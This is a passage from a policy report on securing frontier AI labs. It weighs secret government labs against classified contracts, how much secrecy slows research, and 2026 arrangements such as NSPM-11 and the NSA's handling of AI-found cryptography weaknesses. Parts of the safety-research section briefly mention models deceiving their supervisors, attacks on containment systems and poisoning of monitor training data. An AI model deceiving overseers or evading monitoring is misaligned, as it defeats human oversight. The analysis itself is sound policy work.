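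To keep its equipment current, a one-gigawatt laboratory would need between $5 billion and $6 billion a year, more than Los Alamos spends in total. This assumes that a gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion, Amazon's figure, and that two thirds of that pays for equipment that lasts four or five years. Congress would have to approve most of the replacement money each year, and its approval often comes months late.

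Partnerships with companies could shorten the wait for new hardware. The department's timeline includes machines it is building with AMD, Nvidia and Oracle, and in June NNSA (2026) announced a cloud service with Amazon for secret nuclear weapons data. A cloud supplier can replace its own chips without waiting for the government to order a new supercomputer.

Pay is an easier obstacle to overcome because federal salary scales do not bind contractors. But the Department of Energy reimburses salaries and watches them closely, so officials would have to defend paying a 28-year-old several times what the director of Los Alamos earns. They would also need a substitute for company stock.

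It is less clear who would own the commercial rights. Laboratories can patent some inventions and license them to companies. But all three weapons laboratories are federally funded research and development centers, a legal category for organizations with unusually close access to government plans and data. Under the rules, such a center should be free of conflicts of interest and should not use its special access to compete with private firms. An AI company would have such a conflict if it ran one of these centers while its parent sold a rival to ChatGPT.

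The government could instead own the weights and license older models to any American company. This would fit the economic "offramp" that Harris and Harris want, which would eventually give the public the benefits of a secret project. The companies whose researchers built the models would presumably want something in return.

The nuclear laboratories never had to absorb an existing industry. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress could authorize a takeover of an AI lab, but the Constitution would require fair payment for its code, weights and other property. Alternatively, the company could agree to sell or license that property.

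Transferring an AI lab to a new operator would not guarantee that its staff stayed. When Triad took over Los Alamos, most employees stayed, partly because weapons designers have few other places to work. AI researchers who disliked the new management could join a competitor the same month.

### Hiring a company instead

The alternative is to give a private company a classified contract for a secret unit, as the Pentagon does with defense contractors.

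| | Contractor-run government laboratory | Company with a classified contract |
|---|---|---|
| Site and computers | The government owns them | The company owns or rents them |
| Code and weights | The government would probably own or control them | The company normally keeps what it developed with its own money |
| New chips | Mostly depend on Congress | The company buys them with income from customers and investors |
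| Commercial sales | Need permission and a new legal arrangement | Continue on the open side |
| If the two sides fall out | The government changes the manager and keeps the laboratory | The government loses the supplier and may lose the model |

For building frontier models, a classified contract is better than a contractor-run laboratory on most of these points. The company can keep its pay levels, data centers and non-citizen staff for unclassified work, and it needs public money only for the classified part.

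Its great weakness is in the last row of the table. The Pentagon had Claude on its classified networks when it fell out with Anthropic in February. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September officials were still moving the work to other companies' models and expected to finish by October. That is a wait of about seven months, even though rival models were readily available. According to *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026), the judge who ruled against the Pentagon in August noted that it had kept seeking work with Anthropic after blacklisting the company.

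Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, describe how the government is trying to manage its dependence on technology it does not own. Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, thinks the government cannot replicate that technology. Besides NSPM-11's ban on disabling systems in use, the government manages this dependence by hiring several competing suppliers. This works for finished models. It would protect the government much less if a single company were doing the secret research itself, because a replacement company would need people who understood the work, and compartments would have kept the number of such people small.

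Ownership could be split differently, with the government building a guarded, shielded campus and a company bringing its own chips, staff and models as a tenant with a classified contract. If the company left after a dispute, the government would keep the expensive building and could offer it to another lab. But it would have no right to the company's models unless it had negotiated for a copy of the weights at the start, when the company still wanted the lease.

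## How much secrecy slows research

Researchers on a secret AI campus would get less done than in an open lab, whoever owned the campus. The result of the competition test depends largely on the size of that loss, and Aschenbrenner's 10% figure was only an illustration. Historical evidence is better, though most of it concerns bombs, aircraft and patents.

### Four ways to lose time

Secrecy slows research most visibly by making researchers wait for someone to approve an experiment, bring in a software package or unlock an account that a security system froze by mistake. These delays matter more when the rest of the work is faster. If an experiment takes five days and approval takes one, a researcher works at five sixths (83%) of the pace she would have without the wait. If AI agents cut the experiment to one day and approval still takes one, she works at half the pace she would have without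 the wait. She can queue several experiments at once, but this doesn't help much when each result determines what to try next.

Teams that cannot talk to each other also repeat work. The problem is worst for failed experiments, which may leave no trace outside the team that ran them, whereas successful methods eventually reach the finished model.

Errors last longer when few people can check for them. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter in a handbook for the Energy Department's classifiers, gives an example from the British navy. In 1912 and 1913, strict secrecy was a major reason the navy chose an inferior system for aiming its warships' guns, and it suffered severely for the mistake at the Battle of Jutland in 1916. An AI lab has some protection against such errors because a training method that doesn't work usually produces a worse model, but a mistaken belief that a model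 is safe may take much longer to discover.

Finally, secrecy deters some people from joining classified projects. In 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission said it was struggling to staff its projects because scientists expected that they couldn't publish. This loss is the hardest to measure because nobody knows what the people who stay away would have discovered.

### Groves's compartments and the exception at Los Alamos

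General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told people only what they needed to know for their jobs. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Much of the project was industrial work that suited such rules. An operator at the Oak Ridge uranium plant, for example, could turn a dial correctly without knowing what the uranium was for. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) notes that Groves saw the scientists' contribution as crucial but only one of many critical components.

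Ignorance was dangerous even there. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, recalled traveling to Oak Ridge to explain that the plant was storing uranium in ways that could start a chain reaction.

Los Alamos was different because its scientists did not yet know how to build the bomb. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* describes a June 1943 memo in which Oppenheimer sought a middle ground on sharing information inside the laboratory. Division leaders could give any cleared person general access with a written recommendation, according to OSTI, the Energy Department's technical information office. Groves complained that the laboratory's weekly colloquium covered too much of the overall project, and Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale. They compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still forbade discussion of production schedules and of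 engineering details from Oak Ridge and Chicago, although Los Alamos needed that information.

The closest thing to a measurement is in Feynman's memoirs. The Army had assigned a group of young technicians to run calculating machines at Los Alamos without telling them why, and they solved three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them what the numbers were for, they solved nine in the next three months. Their pace rose ninefold, but they also changed their methods, so secrecy can't explain the whole difference, though Feynman thought they improved the methods because they understood the purpose.

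The Manhattan Project produced a working bomb within three years of opening Los Alamos. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *80 years of nuclear secrets* (2023), the head of the laboratory's classification office credits the success to "a true classification culture". That culture may explain how the project kept its secret, but the project's success is weak evidence that compartments don't slow research, because the people doing the most uncertain research were exempt from the strictest ones. According to the classifiers' handbook, the project also employed most of the leading nuclear scientists in the Allied countries, so the people best able to catch a mistake were already inside. A secret AI program limited to American citizens would lack that advantage.

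Groves admitted to senators in 1946 that withholding information from a scientist meant "decreasing, perhaps in some instances, his ability to do his best work", but he thought security mattered more. The physicist Leo Szilard argued against compartments throughout the war and, according to OSTI, ended up "something of a pariah" in the project's Chicago laboratory.

The exception allowing open discussion inside Los Alamos also weakened security. Open discussion within a secured site is only as safe as the vetting of the people admitted, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the laboratory's theoretical division, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

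### Fast secret aircraft

People who think secrecy and speed are compatible can point to Lockheed's Skunk Works, the division that built the U-2 spy plane and the F-117 stealth fighter. President Eisenhower approved the U-2 in November 1954, and it first flew about eight months later. Lockheed began full development of the F-117 in November 1978, after testing two smaller prototypes, and first flew it in June 1981. The Air Force did not acknowledge the F-117 until 1988.

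These programs were quick partly because secrecy kept outsiders away. Kelly Johnson, who founded the Skunk Works, wanted a tenth to a quarter of the usual staff, few reports and a simple way to change drawings. The CIA paid for the U-2 from a fund exempt from ordinary accounting. Johnson could use secrecy as an excuse to leave out committees that would have slowed an open program. A frontier lab can already make most decisions without asking the government, so secrecy would restrict it without providing this benefit.

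The aircraft also had fixed goals. The U-2, for example, had to carry a camera above 70,000 feet. AI research is seldom so easy to divide up in advance, but a large training run is more like building an aircraft, because it has a fixed design, a schedule and a known list of tasks. Secrecy should therefore slow the run less than the months of experiments before it, when researchers are looking for better methods.

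Even the F-117, which was developed in secret, depended on open science. Its designers calculated how radar would reflect from its flat panels with the help of a paper that a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had published in the 1960s. A secret AI program could likewise keep reading DeepSeek's papers without publishing its own.

The successes are also easier to remember than the failures. The Navy's A-12 was a secret stealth bomber that never flew. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled it in 1991, after the government had spent billions of dollars on it. The contractors argued that the government had learned a great deal about stealth from earlier secret aircraft and had failed to share it with them. No court could settle whether they were right, because a trial of that claim would have exposed the secrets. If they were right, compartments had forced the A-12's engineers to relearn what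 people on earlier secret programs already knew.

### What official reviews found

In 1993 the defense secretary and the head of the CIA set up the Joint Security Commission to look for waste in the security system. The Joint Security Commission's *Understanding Security Costs* (1994) gives the share of operating costs that different programs spent directly on security:

| Type of program | Direct security costs |
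|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0.5% to 1% |
| Classified but acknowledged | 1% to 3% |
| Unacknowledged | 3% to 10%, though one manager estimated up to 40% |

These are rough measurements of money rather than time. The commission separated the visible costs of security, such as guards, locks and safes, from the hidden costs of inefficiency and lost opportunities. It could not measure the hidden costs, but it gave examples. One defense contractor's employees had to change planes on the way to Boston so that nobody would connect their company with the site they were visiting. Another contractor needed to move 170 employees, all with clearances on record, to a new contract with the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency checked each of them again and had processed only 32 after six months. At that rate, processing all 170 would have taken almost three years.

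The commission also found secret programs working on the same technology in two armed services and the Energy Department. One service guarded its program with deadly force, while the Energy Department treated its own as ordinary Secret work. The managers knew about each other's programs but refused to agree on common rules. The commission warned that in other cases the government might unknowingly pay for the same invention several times.

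The Commission on Protecting and Reducing Government Secrecy (1997), chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, reported in its *Overview* that government and industry together spent more than $5.6 billion on protecting classified information in 1995, but said that the intangible harms of secrecy were difficult or impossible to quantify. It repeated a 1970 Pentagon task force's warning that classifying technical information could easily do more harm than good by stifling criticism. It also praised the Skunk Works as a model of successful secrecy, so it did not oppose secret programs as such.

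The complaints continued long after both commissions. In January 2024 the Pentagon announced that it had replaced its roughly 20-year-old classification policy for space programs, because officials thought special access rules were keeping useful information from allies, companies and other parts of the military.

All these reviews conclude that secrecy wastes time, but none quantifies how much it slows research. The classifiers' handbook reports an estimate that information security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project. Serious estimates of that share range from 1% to 50%, so the reviews can't show whether a secret AI lab would work at 95% of its normal pace or 60%.

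### Patents sealed in the Second World War

The best measurement of how secrecy affects research comes from patents. In July 1940, Congress gave the Patent Office the power to keep patent applications secret, similar to the power in the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, roughly one for every 25 applications, and inventors could not appeal them. It lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945.

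Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used the mass release as a natural experiment. An invention filed in 1940 might stay secret for years, and one filed in 1945 for only a few months, so any harm from secrecy should have been greater for the earlier inventions. Sealing delayed the grant of patents filed in 1940 by about two and a half years on average, but barely delayed those filed in 1945. Gross compared sealed patents with unsealed ones from the same technical class and year by counting the later patents that cited each, up to 1979. Patent examiners added most of these citations when they judged two inventions to be closely related, so the count is a rough measure of how much other people built on an idea.

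He found a clear effect among inventors without wartime government research contracts. Relative to comparable unsealed patents, sealed patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to attract a later citation than sealed patents from 1940. The difference came mainly from inventions filed three or four years after the original, and faded after that. Secrecy prevented a few years of follow-up work, but inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

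Secrecy orders also made companies less likely to patent in the affected fields after the war. In the late 1940s, a company with all its wartime applications in a field sealed was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent there than one with almost none sealed, after allowing for prewar patenting. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest for small companies. Gross also searched the catalogs of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new technical terms. About a tenth of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, compared with almost none of those from sealed patents, but the difference had disappeared by 1949.

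However, Gross found no detectable effect on citations to inventions by the government's own research contractors. This may be because the contractors could ask permission to show a sealed invention to trusted companies, such as military suppliers, though Gross does not prove it. This result is the most useful one for AI, because a secret AI program would also let some cleared people share ideas. It suggests that keeping research secret within a large group slows it much less than keeping individuals from sharing it with each other.

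The study is a limited guide to how fast research moves under secrecy. Its citation records begin in 1947, so they can't show how much secrecy slowed anyone during the war. The fields with the most secrecy orders, which included radar and synthetic rubber, grew quickly before and after the war, and the total loss may have been small. A delay of two and a half years would also matter far more in AI, where the computing needed for a given result would halve nearly four times in that period at the field's historical rate.

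The orders kept the inventions secret. New words from the titles of sealed patents remained rare in books until 1945 and became much more common after the patent office lifted the orders.

### Estimates for AI labs

Nobody has published a measurement of how much secrecy slows a frontier lab. Existing estimates are judgments by people who know the work, and few include a number.

AI safety researchers who have written about working under Security Level 5 expect it to slow everyone considerably, especially if a lab adopts it in a hurry. They expect to wait for permission to run experiments or use tools, face limits on exporting data, have fewer colleagues to consult and see fewer results from other teams. They also expect labs to restrict the use of the newest model for research, because an untrusted model with access to everything is itself a security risk. That restriction was a modest burden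 when models mostly answered questions, but it would now deprive researchers of models that do much of their work.

Thiergart's view that strict compartments would slow research prohibitively is also a judgment, as is Aschenbrenner's much lower estimate of 10%. The two may not conflict, because the slowdown depends on which security measures a lab adopts. A cap on outgoing data might slow a lab by a few percent, while compartments between research teams could slow it several times more, so an estimate means little unless the measures it covers are clear.

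*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, shows why people might accept slower research in exchange for secrecy. In the scenario, China steals the weights of the leading American lab's model in early 2027. The government then helps the lab tighten its security, while AI agents continue to speed up its research. The sequence is plausible, but Kokotajlo and his colleagues chose the events, so it is not evidence that a real lab could add that much security without slowing down.

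Anthropic's prototype isolated environments could produce the first real measurement of the slowdown, though any figure from a lab will warrant some caution. A company has reason to overstate the slowdown if it wants to avoid strict rules, or to understate it if it hopes for a government contract.

### Research on making models safe

Security could slow safety research more than other AI research. Much safety work requires the most capable model available. Researchers try new training methods on it, look for ways it could deceive the people supervising it, and attack the systems meant to contain it. Results from an older model may not carry over, so they need access to the newest one, which is the model the lab most wants to restrict.

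Limits on outgoing data would be a particular problem for people who study a model's inner workings. Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 16,000 two-byte numbers per token. Saving all of them takes 3.2 megabytes per token, about 800,000 times as much as the text. At 100 kilobytes a second, the data from a 1,000-token conversation would take almost nine hours to leave the enclave. Researchers would have to do the analysis inside, where the SL5 Standard doesn't allow interactive sessions. They would need to write each question as code, have someone sign it, and wait for the answer before asking the next one.

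If security slows safety research more than capabilities research, a lab will have done less safety research by the time it finishes each new model. Suppose a lab normally takes 12 months to build a new model, and strict security slows its capabilities research to 80% of the normal pace and its safety research to 60%. The new model then takes 15 months, and in that time the safety team does nine months' worth of work instead of 12.

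A lab could reduce the gap by giving safety researchers the first places in the enclave and the fastest approvals. It could also have agents run many of the tests inside, though a lab worried about a model should not rely on copies of that model to check it. Outside researchers would be harder to accommodate. Most would have to work on older or openly available models, and the lab would lose critics with no stake in its success.

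Weak security also endangers safety research. An attacker who can corrupt the data used to train a model's monitoring system may not need to steal the model. A stolen model could end up with people who remove its safeguards. These risks are good reasons to protect the newest model, but they don't require keeping the safety team away from it.

### When the delay is worth it

A simple calculation shows how much slowdown a lab could accept. Suppose security reduces the pace of research to a fraction *f* of normal for *T* months. The lab does *fT* months' worth of work in that time, so it loses (1 − *f*)*T* months. Suppose also that security prevents a theft that would otherwise have happened with probability *p* and would have erased a lead of *L* months. On average, that saves *pL* months. Security is worth the delay if

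(1 − *f*)*T* < *pL*

With a lead of six months, a 50% chance of theft and a year of strict security, the average saving is three months. The lab can therefore afford to lose three months out of 12, so *f* must exceed 0.75. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Lead at risk | Chance of theft prevented | Time under strict security | Pace must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 50% | 12 months | 75% |
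| 6 months | 50% | 24 months | 87.5% |
| 6 months | 10% | 12 months | 95% |
| 3 months | 50% | 12 months | 87.5% |
| 12 months | 50% | 12 months | 50% |

Several small losses can together push a lab below its break-even pace. If waiting slowed research by 10%, repeated work by 5%, uncaught errors by 5% and missing people by 10%, the lab would run at 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 73% of its normal pace, just below the break-even point in the first row. These figures are invented, and the one for missing people is probably too low for a classified program, since a citizenship rule could exclude 30% or more of a lab's researchers.

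The formula also assumes that security works perfectly. Even the Manhattan Project had more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). If security only reduced the chance of theft from 50% to 10%, *p* would be 0.4, and the pace in the first example would have to exceed 80%. If former employees leaked algorithmic insights, the benefit would be smaller still.

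Other omissions from the formula make security look worse than it is. A rival might steal from an open lab more than once in a year, and it might sabotage a model as well as copy one. Secrecy can also keep a rival from correcting a mistake. German scientists mismeasured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons and gave up on graphite for their reactors. American scientists had the correct figure but did not publish it. The Germans might have made much better progress if they had seen it. Withholding a single figure could therefore delay a rival by more than the lead the formula counts.

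The calculation also compares labs by their average lead, which ignores how certain that lead is. At the break-even point in the first example, a secure lab is certain to keep three months of its six-month lead, while an open lab has an even chance of keeping all six or none. If a lab needed two months to make a dangerous model safe before a rival caught up, the secure lab would always have enough time, and the open lab would have enough only half the time. If it needed four months, the secure lab would never have enough, and the open lab would still have an even chance.

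## Partial secrecy and the arrangements of 2026

Strict security causes more delay when it covers more of a lab's research or lasts longer. Several arrangements short of full classification are meant to limit its coverage, its duration, or both.

A commercial lab can put its most sensitive work in a secret unit and let its other teams work as usual. If the unit did a tenth of the lab's research and worked at 60% of the normal pace, the lab would lose only 4% of its output, provided the other teams could manage without the unit's results. Meta has something close to this without classification. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other employees cannot enter, and that even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

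Secrecy can also cover a single subject, such as code-breaking, wherever in the company people work on it. With standby measures, a lab prepares for strict security but keeps working normally until it decides to switch to it. The remaining option is a law that requires labs to protect their models to a set standard without classifying anything, so non-citizens keep their jobs and the lab keeps its customers.

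### Security on standby

The SL5 Task Force wants American labs to be able to activate Security Level 5 within three to six months of choosing to. A lab can move staff, cut network connections and load the weights onto guarded machines in six months, but building a shielded data center or designing security features into a chip takes far longer, so those have to exist already. The lab also needs a tested copy of all its software beforehand, or it will spend the six months finding out what is missing. If the plan relies on government clearances, which take about eight months, staff have to apply before anyone decides to activate.

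Some of the protection must always be on. A data center that runs for two years with ordinary security lets in thousands of technicians and software packages, and any of them could leave behind a device or program that stays dormant until the stricter security is turned on. The lab would have to guard the critical machines from the day they arrived, or replace them when it turned on the stricter security.

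Standby works better for weights than for ideas because a model trained after activation is protected from the start, unlike a training method that staff have already discussed.

Choosing when to activate may be the hardest part. Some estimates put China's models only 90 days behind American ones, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). A lab that waited until it had a dangerous model would leave it exposed for at least that long, so it has to act on a forecast. It will also be tempted to wait, because activating would slow it down relative to rivals that do not. A trigger agreed in advance, such as a set score on a test of automated research, would make the decision harder to put off. The SL5 Task Force warns that on the default path, Level 5 will probably arrive after AI has automated AI research.

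### Rules without classification

Other dangerous industries have strict security without much classification. Owners of private nuclear power plants, for example, must keep armed guards and run background checks on their staff. The details of their guard plans are unclassified, but the law still forbids unauthorized disclosure.

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes for RAND, including ones for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. They found that a regime needs a capable organization in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and security had more gaps. They then sketched three regimes for AI, plus a fourth option that relies on voluntary cooperation:

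| | Labs covered | Main pressure on a lab | Security | Burden on labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | All that build high-risk models | Penalties, or an order to suspend operations | High | Heavy |
| Authorization for federal use | Those that want government business | Loss of that business | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Those that join | Public loss of the certificate | Medium to low | Light |
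| Self-regulation with government help | Those that cooperate | Market forces | Low | Light |

The ratings are the researchers' judgments and largely reflect how many labs each option covers and how much pressure it can put on them. They still help show what a government gives up when it chooses a gentler option. Authorization for federal use looks especially weak for frontier labs because Pentagon AI contracts are tiny compared with their commercial sales.

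Only the first option seems likely to bring a reluctant lab close to Level 5. Mitch and colleagues imagine a new institute in the Commerce Department that would inspect labs, send government hackers to attack them and protect whistleblowers. But Congress would have to pass a law, and the institute would need a finished Level 5 standard, which does not exist yet.

### What the government has set up

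The government has so far chosen something close to the fourth option. NSPM-11, the national security memorandum of June 5, 2026, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies. The White House said agencies may use these partnerships to share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, run joint attack exercises and improve data center security. Agencies may also pay for security research that companies cannot do alone, and offer labs technical support like that provided to defense contractors.

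This is much of what Nevo and the SL5 Task Force had asked for. The memorandum also calls for a test range where agencies can try out AI for national security, alongside the high-security computing sites, if Congress pays for them. However, nothing obliges a lab to accept help or meet any security standard. A classified annex was due in September, so the public cannot read all of the policy.

Model testing is more secretive. The framework that grew out of the president's June 2 order gives the government a 30-day preview of frontier models. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that officials had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents. The framework is unclassified, but its benchmarks and the thresholds for which models it covers are classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but a smaller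 lab might not know whether its next model needs a preview.

The White House Accord goes further towards outside checks. AI companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on September 29, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). In December, Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. Each company will also choose and presumably pay its own auditor, which can make auditors reluctant to report bad news.

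### The cryptography case

The best real test of partial secrecy came in late 2026, when AI models found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google began private conversations in the summer with the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The labs described unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics that could help to break encryption. They had not broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

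*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA wanted any further research confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. That would amount to a compartment inside a commercial company. Reuters' sources said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, Google's had stopped in November and OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei was less sure that every lab had complied.

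On December 2 the NSA publicly urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses. The companies had reported them to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

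The warning went badly at first. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages that left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was. On the day the NSA called for an immediate upgrade, it also joined a statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". People who could not see the evidence had to guess, and some assumed the worst. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, lost more than 20% of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026).

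The secret did hold for months, though, and the methods are still unpublished. The companies kept selling their products, and defenders got a warning they could act on.

Cryptography suits this treatment unusually well because an expert can usually tell whether research attacks a widely used cipher, and because replacements for the weak ciphers already existed. A more efficient way to train models is harder to distinguish from ordinary research, and its owner has no reason to warn anyone about it.

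Even here, the secrecy may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other, so a third could too. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

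Secrecy is still worth having if it lasts until people have replaced the weak encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish replacing theirs by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended, but many organizations will take longer. Secrecy also does less to protect messages that a spy agency has already recorded, because the agency can decrypt them whenever it learns how.

The case also shows why it is hard to keep only one subject secret. A pause stops researchers from looking for weaknesses, but the models can still find them, so both companies had to add safeguards to their commercial and internal models and tighten security around the most capable ones. A thief who took the weights could remove the safeguards and continue the research elsewhere. Keeping the subject secret therefore requires strong protection for every copy of the model, including those the lab uses for unrelated work.

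The NSA is considering stricter rules, according to Geo News. People in the AI industry would need clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the agency would see any significant findings first, and labs would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. The NSA had little success when it tried to control academic cryptography in the 1970s, and the US government's attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s failed.

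Waiting for a clearance would make the pause much longer for anyone who doesn't have one. One source said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. An eight-month wait would be almost three times China's estimated 90-day lag. The government could avoid most of this delay by starting with people who already hold clearances, but some of the best cryptographers at the labs are not American. Reuters' other source said some of them could lose access to their own work if it were classified.

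Sam Altman said officials were right to decide who sees what and when. He called encryption "a little bit of special case" because the government's interest in it is so strong. That argument is reasonable for code-breaking, which the state has long treated as its own business, but it would not automatically extend to research on training methods.

### NSA reviews and intelligence hires

The cryptography dispute also revealed a wider practice. On December 6, VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public had known and occasionally delays them. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and wrote that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

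VandeHei does not name the models or his sources, so "several" may include the two that Anthropic had to withdraw in June. If those two are not included, the government has been stopping products without even sending the kind of letter that Anthropic received. He thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to attack top models and handle an encryption crisis. If he is right, a civilian regulator like the one RAND imagined would have to borrow NSA staff or spend years hiring its own.

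The labs have been recruiting from the intelligence agencies. According to Constantin's summary of the Financial Times, OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years in charge of corporate security. It also walls off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited intelligence staff to watch for threats among its employees, and says it expects spies and others to keep applying for jobs under false identities.

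These recruits know how states spy, which is part of the expertise Aschenbrenner thought only a government could supply, but they cannot bring the government's files or its power to prosecute. They also bring the labs closer to the agencies that review their models. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, sits on OpenAI's board, and David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, advises Anthropic. Such people can make sensitive disclosures much easier to arrange, but outsiders may doubt that a company with these ties would resist an improper request.

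### Who can check any of this

Secret reviews leave courts little to examine. Anthropic could sue over the Pentagon's supply chain label because officials had made a formal decision. A request to pause research may involve no such decision to challenge, and a lab that refuses it still needs the government's goodwill for its next model. NSPM-11 also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

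*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported in September on a lawsuit against federal agencies over the testing framework, and on criticism from the group Protect Democracy. The allegation is that secrecy could hide corruption or the manipulation of AI models. For example, officials who can delay a product under unpublished criteria could favor companies that please the president. The allegation does not prove that this has happened, but secrecy also makes proof hard to get.

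In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported in August that some lawmakers had also attacked the administration's "ad-hoc" AI strategy while officials worked with companies on secret safety measures. Members of the intelligence committees can ask for classified briefings, but only about reviews they know about. Outside evaluators are in a worse position because they can neither tell whether a classified benchmark measures anything useful nor repeat a test that led officials to reject a model.

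Soghoian has a more specific worry about the NSA, which both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. He told Reuters that one never knows "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". An agency that learns of a weakness first could exploit it for a while before warning anyone. According to VandeHei, the NSA issued its warning in this case sooner than even the companies expected, which is some evidence against the worry. But outsiders cannot know what the agency did with the findings in the months before.

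Supporters of the current approach have good replies on some points. If the government published its benchmarks, companies could train their models to pass them, and attackers might learn what to try from a detailed account of a failed test. Informal cooperation is also much faster than legislation, which would have taken too long to address an encryption weakness. VandeHei, who revealed the reviews, called the handling of the encryption problem "smart, proactive thinking".

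Those replies justify hiding test questions and methods of attack, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding how many models the government has delayed, for how long, under what legal authority, and how a company can appeal. Cleared experts from outside the government could check the classified benchmarks and say publicly whether they are sound. Publishing figures on delayed models would also have a precedent. In 1980 a House committee reported how many invention secrecy orders had been in force over the previous decades without revealing the inventions that were still secret.
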